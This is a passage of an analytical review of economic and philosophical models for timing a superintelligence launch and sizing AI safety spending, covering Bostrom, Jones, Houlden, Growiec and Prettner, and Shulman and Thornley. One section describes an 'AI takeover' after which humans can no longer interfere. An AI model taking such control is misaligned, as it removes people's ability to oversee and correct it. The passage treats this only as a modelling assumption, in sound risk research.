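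The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Giving extra weight to people with few years left favours the old and an earlier launch, while giving it to people who have had few years so far favours the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and the 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it.

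The most serious challenge is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer is no great benefit. On this view, a successful launch is worth less and a failed one mainly harms the young, who have not yet reached 70, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people because old age today often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that old people value extra years highly even when they are ill, although it is weak evidence of how much they would value another thousand.

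On his account, concern for relatives makes little difference to the best launch time, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers.

### Fast progress followed by a short pause

Developers cannot yet launch superintelligence, and safety work is unlikely to proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems. Once developers have built it but not yet deployed it, researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years and 25 percent a year for the next year. After that it falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year from then on.

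If AGI were ready today and carried a 20 percent risk, these assumptions would bring the risk down to about 10.5 percent in 1.3 years. The best policy is to launch then, because waiting another year would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point. This model includes a 3 percent discount rate, a doubling in the quality of life and γ = 0.26. Across Bostrom's scenarios, many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes safety progress slows. The exact lengths therefore depend on a schedule that nobody has measured. The general result, that a pause is worth more when researchers can study the finished system, requires only the assumption that they learn faster by studying it.

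If people can also speed up the development of AGI, they often should, and then pause before launch. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that AGI would normally arrive in five years, with the risk falling by 5 percent a year until then. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best policy in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. If the initial risk is 95 percent, the best policy is to take the full five years to build AGI and then pause for another five.

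The model may understate the risk of hurrying. It includes the safety work lost by rushing through the first phase, but not the possibility that rushing makes researchers careless or intensifies a race between companies. A race would also make the pause harder to carry out. Bostrom likes the idea of the leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so one developer could not pause for 1.3 years without falling behind. If developers hurried and then failed to pause, they would miss the rapid safety gains that justified hurrying.

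The best length for the pause also depends on mortality during it. If weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build bioweapons, the pause should be shorter. If a medical breakthrough slowed ageing, people could wait much longer for safer AI. In the scenario with AGI available today, an initial risk of 80 percent and slow later progress, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years if mortality drops to the level expected after a successful launch, and to 34 years if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5 percent. One reader objected that the paper assigns no probability to such a breakthrough and does not mention cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Another argued that cryonics was a better bet than a risky launch. Bostrom answered that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to launch later, but that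 longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

In another version of the model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is. They consider seven levels of risk from 1 to 99 percent equally likely, and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails 30 percent of its tests. Developers who can respond to the results do better than those who fix a launch date in advance, by up to 3.6 percent in expected utility. Testing lengthens the average pause in some scenarios and shortens it in others. In one scenario, it cuts the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, so the tests would seem harmful if judged only by that risk.

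### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom planned to include an analysis from the impersonal perspective, with the aim of minimising existential risk, but left it for future work that he says might never get done. He also writes that his results do not by themselves support any policy. In practice, a pause could come too early, drive research underground or into military programmes, or become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ended.

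In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He complains that if critics attack the accelerationist conclusions, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one perspective. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they publish first, especially when a premature launch could prevent the other half of the analysis from appearing. A LessWrong commenter, habryka, adds that Bostrom's paper does not always keep its claims conditional, since it calls surgery the appropriate analogy without saying from whose perspective. That criticism is fair, although the abstract states the person-affecting stance and a section before the first model explains it.

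Bostrom replied to similar complaints on the forum that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible, complex view whose parts are worth examining separately for what they imply. He also thinks that governments behave more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. For example, they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for the current population. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out, as long as everyone alive today is happy.

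### Preferences and consent

Jan Kulveit objects that life-years leave out much of what existing people want. They may want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. Leaving these wishes out would mean, in the surgery analogy, that a social planner decided when to operate, whatever the patient preferred. Bostrom replied that his section on relatives covers concern for children, and that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He wrote that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

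A living person's wish for humanity to continue is an interest of someone who already exists, so a person-affecting model could include it. Leaving it out means choosing to measure people's interests in years of healthy life, which the person-affecting view does not require.

Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, but he offers no survey to support this. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom compares an analysis of the options to advice for a patient, who still makes the final decision. The comparison is weaker for AI because people can't opt out of a launch the way a patient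 can refuse an operation.

### The 97 percent deal

A footnote in the paper suggests that the risk can also represent the share of humanity expected to die in a launch. One reader used this to construct a deal in which 97 percent of people die for certain so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. In the now-or-never model, this deal is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. But its survivors could have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the deal to the gamble. Since almost everyone would find the deal abhorrent, the reader concludes that they should reject the gamble too.

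Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include other considerations. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery would also divide people into winners and losers, while the gamble on superintelligence would affect everyone alike.

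The reader replied that the later models also recommend launching at high risks. For example, if the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best policy in the basic timing model is to launch once the risk reaches 32 percent. Bostrom's point about fairness gives some people a reason to prefer the gamble. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is less convincing, because developers who launch a system they believe has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone are doing more than letting technology progress.

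The same reader also calculated how long people could wait if they gave up some of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a sacrifice of 10 percent would extend the wait from 8 months, the best wait for people now alive, to 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,008 more years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6 to about 6 percent. Eleven years is the longest wait this sacrifice allows, though not necessarily the best one. The calculation also shows that people now alive gain little from exact timing, since waiting 8 months instead of launching at once adds less than one year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years.

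## Economic growth weighed against extinction risk

Bostrom's launch models measure the benefits of AI in years of life. Economists more often measure them in consumption, the goods and services that people use, and then have to decide how much risk to life to accept in exchange for more consumption. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who works on growth, studies that trade-off with two small models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. In his models, an imaginary social planner chooses for everyone to maximise expected welfare.

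### The planner's problem

In the first model, the planner decides for how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at the rate g and carries a risk h of human extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, N people consume the higher amount for ever. With a discount rate r and today's consumption set to 1, the planner maximises

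e^(−hT) × (N/r) × u(e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c. This is the P × K rule again, with e^(−hT) as the chance of survival and the rest as the value given survival.

The factor N/r multiplies every option equally, so it does not affect the best T. A larger or longer future does not make this planner more cautious, because the gain from growth lasts as long as the future that extinction would destroy. The five-year pause in the running example was different, because humanity lost a fixed number of years to it.

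For u, Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

Here γ is the same risk aversion coefficient as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, and the constant ū sets how much better life is than death, which has a utility of zero. Jones derives ū from the value of a statistical life, which implies that a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. This gives a ū of 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3.

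| Consumption compared with today | Value of a year, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 10 times as high | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 55 times as high | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.4998 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to it, but when γ is 2, every doubling halves the remaining distance to a ceiling of 7. Utility in this formula has a ceiling, which economists call being *bounded*, whenever γ is above 1. However rich people become, a year can then be at most a sixth better than today's if γ is 2, or a twelfth better if γ is 3.

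### A one-in-three chance of extinction

Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, and brings a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, a figure he says he made up for illustration. With logarithmic utility, each year of AI adds 0.1 to the value of a year of life, however rich people already are. The expected loss from extinction is 1 percent of that value, which is 0.06 at first and rises to 0.1 when a year of life is worth 10. The planner stops using AI at that point, because the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss. Getting from 6 to 10 takes 40 years of AI, during which consumption grows 55-fold. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

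The planner gains little by accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction. Expected utility rises 12 percent, from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.70. Stopping after 20 years would raise it to 6.55, almost four-fifths of that gain, with an 18 percent risk. Someone with even a modest extra reason to avoid extinction would therefore accept only a much smaller risk than one in three.

If the yearly risk doubles to 2 percent, the expected loss from the first year is 0.12 and the gain is still only 0.1, so the planner never turns the AI on. The best running time shortens gradually between these two cases. At 1.5 percent a year, it is just under seven years, with a total risk of just under 10 percent.

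If the yearly risk falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50 percent. The lower yearly risk makes extinction more likely overall because the planner uses the AI for much longer.

The planner runs the AI for less time when γ is larger. The planner stops when a year of life is worth g/h years of consumption, which is 10 years when growth (g) is 10 percent a year and the extinction risk (h) is 1 percent a year. If γ is 2, a year of life reaches that value once consumption has risen by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2 percent.

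Life is worth more relative to consumption when people are richer, so rich and poor people should disagree about AI. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2 percent, a person with average American consumption would never run the AI, but someone with half that consumption would want to run it for more than five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction. People also differ in γ. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones remarks that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

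### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date. In the main version, the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate is 2 percent a year.

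The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept. Jones uses 1.01 to stand for a γ of 1. The row for 1.5 applies his formula to a value between those he uses.

| γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10%, mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 33.7% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
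| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The case of infinite consumption represents a *singularity*, in which AI makes growth explode. If γ is 2, living at the ceiling of 7 from now on has a discounted value of 7/0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth of 2 percent gives 325, because people approach the ceiling slowly, and growth of 10 percent gives 341.7. Infinite wealth would therefore add only 25 to the value of ordinary growth, and the planner would accept at most a 25/350, or 7.1 percent, risk of extinction to get it.

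If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1.

Philip Trammell has pointed out that new products may raise the ceiling on utility over time. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicines, so infinite wealth may be worth more in the future than it is now. If AI doubled the ceiling in the example with γ at 2, the extinction risk tolerated in exchange for infinite consumption would rise from 7 to 54 percent.

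### Why γ and mortality pull in opposite directions

Under the P × K rule, the planner adopts AI if the probability of survival is greater than the ratio of the future's value without AI to its value with AI. For growth of 10 percent, that ratio is about 0.65 when γ is 1.01, 0.95 when γ is 2, and 0.98 when γ is 3. When γ is 10, it is above 0.998, and the planner tolerates a risk of only 0.14 percent. As the ratio approaches 1, maximising expected value becomes equivalent to minimising the probability of catastrophe. A modeller who thinks that extra wealth soon stops mattering can therefore use the second objective as a good approximation of the first, as long as wealth is AI's only benefit.

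Longer lives undo this because Jones's formula limits the value of a year, not the number of years. Halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. The discounted number of life-years rises by a third. Losing a quarter of this larger total would bring it back to where it started, so the planner accepts a risk of about 25 percent for the lower mortality alone, whether γ is 2 or 3. In Jones's words, mortality reductions are "in the same units" as extinction risk. (Bostrom's γ, by contrast, reduces the value of extra years as well, which would lower the tolerated risk.)

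Whether AI's benefits justify its extinction risk may depend more on how much it lowers mortality than on how much it raises growth. With γ at 2, halving mortality without faster growth justifies a risk of 26 percent, while raising growth to 10 percent without lowering mortality justifies a risk of 4.9 percent.

### When the planner can pause

Jones's first planner gives up all growth by turning the AI off and cannot make it safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (effective altruists), changes both assumptions. If the economy still grows by 2 percent a year without AI, turning it off sacrifices less growth, and extinction destroys that future growth too. With γ at 1.01, AI growth of 10 percent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction falls from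 31 to 14 percent.

Houlden then lets the planner pause before running the AI. Growth under AI is now 30 percent a year, and the yearly risk from AI starts at 1 percent and falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of the pause. In his original results, the best policy included no pause unless γ was low. In August 2025, he reported that his code had returned local optima, which beat similar choices but not all the alternatives. With the corrected code, the best policy includes a pause in cases where the original table showed none.

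A direct calculation from the same assumptions shows why. Take a γ of 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a yearly risk that falls by 10 percent for each year of waiting. Without a pause, the planner runs the AI for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2.4 percent. The best policy is to pause for about 14 years, until the yearly risk is 0.24 percent, and then run the AI for about six years. This lowers the total risk to about 1.5 percent, and the longer run makes people much richer. The planner loses little by waiting, because faster growth isn't worth much at a γ of 2.

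Houlden's results for a fixed six-month pause should also be read with caution. They show a loss for planners with a higher γ, even when the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1 to 0.9 percent. But if γ is 2 and the discount rate is 4 percent, the delay lowers expected value by about 0.1 percent and the reduced risk raises it by about 0.3 percent. Houlden's planner can wait for safer AI but cannot spend money to make it safer, an option Jones included in a later model.

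### Extinction at a later date

Extinction might come long after people deploy AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how far off a guaranteed extinction would have to be for a planner to accept it in exchange for faster growth. They measure the time from "AI takeover", when AI systems begin to make the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. They assume that growth cannot explode before the takeover because slow human decisions would hold it back. Even their best outcome therefore includes a takeover, by an AI that has good goals and can correct them as it learns.

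In the main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and consumption grows by 30 percent a year after takeover, compared with 1.75 percent without it. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after takeover. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Earliest acceptable extinction |
|---|---|
| Main case | 196 years |
| γ of 1 | 42 years |
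| γ of 2 | 379 years |
| Discount rate of 0.2% | 3,567 years |
| Discount rate of 1% | 613 years |
| Discount rate of 5% | 118 years |
| Growth of 5% after takeover | 228 years |
| Growth of 40% after takeover | 194 years |

Growth hardly matters here because utility is already close to its ceiling. If γ is 1, utility has no ceiling, and raising growth from 5 to 40 percent brings the acceptable date forward from 92 years to 37.

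If extinction could come only at the moment of takeover, the same planner tolerates a risk of 0.28 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the paper's table and discussion of the results support 0.28.) This threshold and the 196 years are the same result, because at a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after 196 years carries 0.28 percent of the total weight, which is what faster growth is worth to this planner. If extinction could come only 50 years after takeover, the years lost would carry 22 percent of the weight, so the planner tolerates a risk of 0.28/0.22, or about 1.2 percent.

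This planner appears extremely cautious about an immediate catastrophe, yet would accept humanity's certain extinction in 196 years in exchange for a gain of 0.28 percent. The objective of minimising the probability of catastrophe would rule out that trade.

Both thresholds also depend on how much the planner values being alive. Jones fits utility to a value of life, whereas Growiec and Prettner set it to zero at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. The figures in their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, so someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones.

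If survival instead required a sixteenth of today's consumption, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, as in Jones. The tolerated immediate risk would rise from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, and certain extinction would become acceptable after 63 years instead of 196. Growiec and Prettner vary γ, growth and the discount rate, but not the consumption needed for survival. Their conclusion that a planner with a γ above 1 would reject AI unless it were almost completely safe is therefore much less robust than it looks.

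### Giving more weight to people not yet born

None of these planners gives much weight to people who will live centuries from now. Jones's second planner counts people born after the decision, but people already alive still account for about two-thirds of the total if births and deaths balance before AI arrives and a year of life keeps the same value. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, everything after the first century carries 5 percent of the weight.

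If utility is bounded and AI only raises consumption, giving future people more weight makes the planner more cautious. With γ at 2, when Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, the extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. At a discount rate of zero, it falls to zero. Ordinary growth would bring people close to the upper limit on utility within a couple of centuries anyway, so AI mainly gets them there sooner. Without discounting, reaching the limit at once is worth only about seven extra years of life at that level. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, that justifies a risk of about 0.0007 percent.

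Without a ceiling, patience has the opposite effect. In Growiec and Prettner's model with a γ of 1 and growth of 30 percent, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the tolerated immediate risk from 34 to 88 percent, because the difference in wealth keeps growing. They call this the general pattern, but in their table the tolerated risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent when γ is 1.5.

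The planner also accepts more risk if AI lowers mortality. At the lower discount rate, Jones finds that halving mortality, together with infinite consumption, justifies an extinction risk of over 90 percent even if γ is 3. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point, and the welfare of the extra people dominates the total. He also gives an example without permanent population growth, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve this.

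*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), shows how much the tolerated extinction risk depends on the value given to additional people. It lets AI raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, which raises the tolerated risk from 30 to 52 percent. Two versions that give less weight to each additional person lower it to 36 and 8 percent. The 36 percent figure is unreliable because that version uses the logarithm of population, and harsimony sets the starting population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the version gives today's world no more value than extinction.

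These high tolerances for risk depend on the choice being between adopting AI now and never having its benefits. In Jones's example with constant births, humanity could last a million years and AI would double everyone's lifespan, but waiting 50 years would make it safer. The population would be half as large during the wait, which would reduce the total years of life lived over the million years by 0.0025 percent. A planner who counts all those people equally should wait if that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.0025 percentage points. The same planner would accept a 50 percent risk if the only alternative were to give up AI for ever.

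## How much to spend on AI safety

In the models of the last section, planners decide whether and when to use AI but cannot pay to make it safer. Once they can, they have to decide how much to spend, and aiming only to minimise the probability of catastrophe doesn't help, because it justifies any spending that lowers the risk. Suppose AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, money can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's GDP spent on safety halves the removable part that is left. The first year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, while the tenth lowers it by about 0.0005 percentage points. A planner who wants only the lowest risk would spend the tenth as readily as the first and stop when people have nothing left to give up. The planner would stop earlier only if more spending eventually raised the risk, for instance because impoverished countries go to war.

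Ranking projects by their cost per percentage point of risk removed shows which to fund first, but not how much to spend in total. Modellers can set a separate limit, as Gan (2026) does in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In this model, a regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe while AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts, but may reduce service to AI customers by only a fixed amount. If that amount is 11.5 percent of the service customers would otherwise get during the period, extra safety research cuts the risk from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent. A higher limit could allow the risk to be cut further, and the objective of minimising risk gives no basis for choosing 11.5 percent over 20 or 50.

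Minimising risk also cannot justify devoting a fixed share of resources to safety. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Either figure may still be sensible on other grounds.

### Where an expected-value model stops

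Expected-value models stop when the next dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a person who divides an income between consumption c and safety spending x before a single moment of danger. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where δ(x) is the risk of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it for coming later. At the best level of spending,

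u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. As safety spending rises, people have less to consume, so each dollar of consumption matters more, while each extra dollar spent on safety removes less risk. The two sides are equal at some level of spending, unless even the first dollar is worth more as consumption.

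Jones converts V to dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, the amount people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value is $10 million. Economists estimate it from surveys, or from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Jones uses $10 million, which is typical of the figures US government agencies use and about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

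In the baseline, the danger comes after ten years. A 40-year-old would by then have about 30 years left instead of 40. This and discounting lower the value of the life at stake to roughly 120 years of consumption. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction, half of which spending can remove. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He sets the risk aversion coefficient (θ in this paper) at 2. His solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

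Since most of these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The effectiveness of spending varied just as widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent, typically because the risk was very low or spending could do little to reduce it.

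These estimates include only benefits to the people making the sacrifice. When Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the baseline share rises to 29.5 percent. The average share across the simulations rises to 18.4 percent, and the proportion of simulations with zero spending falls to 15 percent.

### Ten years of costs

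These shares are too high on Jones's own assumptions. In his baseline, spending a full year's GDP cuts the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. With a life valued at 120 years of consumption, that cut is worth 0.3 years of GDP. Even the first dollar spent returns only 42 cents in benefits. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but removing all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years of GDP.

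Jones's condition compares the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with the cost of only one year of saving, even though the saving lasts for ten years. Jones avoids this mistake in his introduction by spreading the $100,000 over two decades, which gives about 5 percent of GDP a year before adjusting for how well the spending works. If the condition counts all ten years of costs, the best share to spend in the baseline is zero.

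The table compares the two versions. The rows for risks of 5 and 10 percent apply Jones's condition to values that he does not report.

| Assumption | Jones's condition | With ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% risk | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 1% risk, one future generation counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |

The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's baseline result holds for a risk of 10 percent rather than 1 percent. A rough calculation suggests that spending nothing would be best in well over three-quarters of the cases in his main simulations, rather than a third.

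A 2002 result from information security supports the correction. Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, the best budget for protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss it guards against. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same limit for controls on AI agents. In Jones's baseline, the limit would be 37 percent of 0.6 years of GDP, or about 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

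The case for heavy spending still holds if the risk is higher than Jones assumes or if spending reduces it more effectively. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, although the questions were not specifically about the next ten years. In slides from July 2025, he lists the evidence on how well spending works among his open questions.

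*The Economics of p(doom)* also leaves out the effectiveness of safety spending when it estimates how much consumption a planner would give up to be certain that AI turns out well. Even at the lowest risk estimates found among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10 percent every year, forever. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety, since it spends close to zero percent of GDP on it. That conclusion assumes that more spending would remove much of the risk.

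### A cost-benefit test for a package of measures

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley evaluate a specific package instead of looking for the best total budget. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

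Their package for the United States includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The calculation has six steps:

1. The measures cost about $320 billion over a decade, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.
2. They lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
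3. A catastrophe would kill at least five of at most nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent reduces it to $646 billion.
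6. About 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost.

Most of these choices are deliberately cautious. The benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, with the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a discount rate of 3 percent and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

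The estimated reduction in risk is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Nobody has measured this effect, although one in a thousand sounds like a low bar. On their cautious figures, the package costs more than it is worth to living Americans if it reduces risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

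AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the $320 billion package, and measures against pandemics for about $300 billion. On the same cautious figures, the benefits to living Americans would cover that $10 billion if it lowered the risk by 0.002 percentage points, or about 1 in 50,000. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Their claim that governments spend far too little is therefore easier to defend for AI safety than for the package as a whole.

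Shulman and Thornley also assume that spending reduces risk far more than Jones assumes. The $400 billion is about 1.3 percent of one year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk by about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth of the cut that Shulman and Thornley expect. If spending were as effective as they think, the optimal amount in Jones's model with ten years of costs would be about 1.3 percent of GDP a year for a decade. In a Stanford business school article by Gilson (2026), Jones recommends at least 1 percent, or more than $310 billion a year. That advice could be right, but it depends on spending being more effective than his own baseline assumes.

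### Objections to the calculation

In the forum discussion *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, a commenter doubts that the package would pass a cost-benefit test in other countries. Britain has a fifth of America's population, and its government values a life at about a fifth as much. If Britain paid for the package alone, the ratio of benefits to costs would therefore be about 25 times lower, and even the ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Thornley answers that countries could share the cost. The commenter replies that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they benefit everyone.

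The commenter also points out that a government should judge each part of the package separately. On the cautious figures, the average dollar returns only about $1.60, so the least effective measures probably cost more than they are worth. Thornley accepts the point but thinks that every measure might be worth its cost on more realistic assumptions. He answers the complaint that the estimates are speculative by saying that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is a reason not to treat an uncertain benefit as zero, though a government choosing among many speculative proposals will tend to pick ones with overestimated benefits.

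### Why not a longtermist budget

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should ask governments for no more than this kind of analysis supports. They contrast this approach with a "strong longtermist policy", which treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss and so would accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. Under such a policy, a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. To fund these projects, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks.

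They call this policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it because most citizens would withdraw their support. They also see moral objections to imposing it, and a practical danger that people will shut longtermists out of politics altogether if they suspect them of wanting such sacrifices.

In the same discussion, the commenter agrees that feasibility limits policy but denies that appealing to future generations is undemocratic. Elected leaders sometimes persuade the public to accept a moral cause, as with the abolition of slavery. Longtermists can also accept limits on the sacrifices that governments may impose. Thornley has no objection to persuasion, but doubts that a government could use a longtermism with such limits to work out how much a programme must reduce risk per $1 billion to be worth funding. Cost-benefit analysis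 does give a figure, though it depends on whose willingness to pay the government counts.

Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which would save few people alive today but could allow survivors to rebuild. Longtermists could raise that amount by persuading more people.

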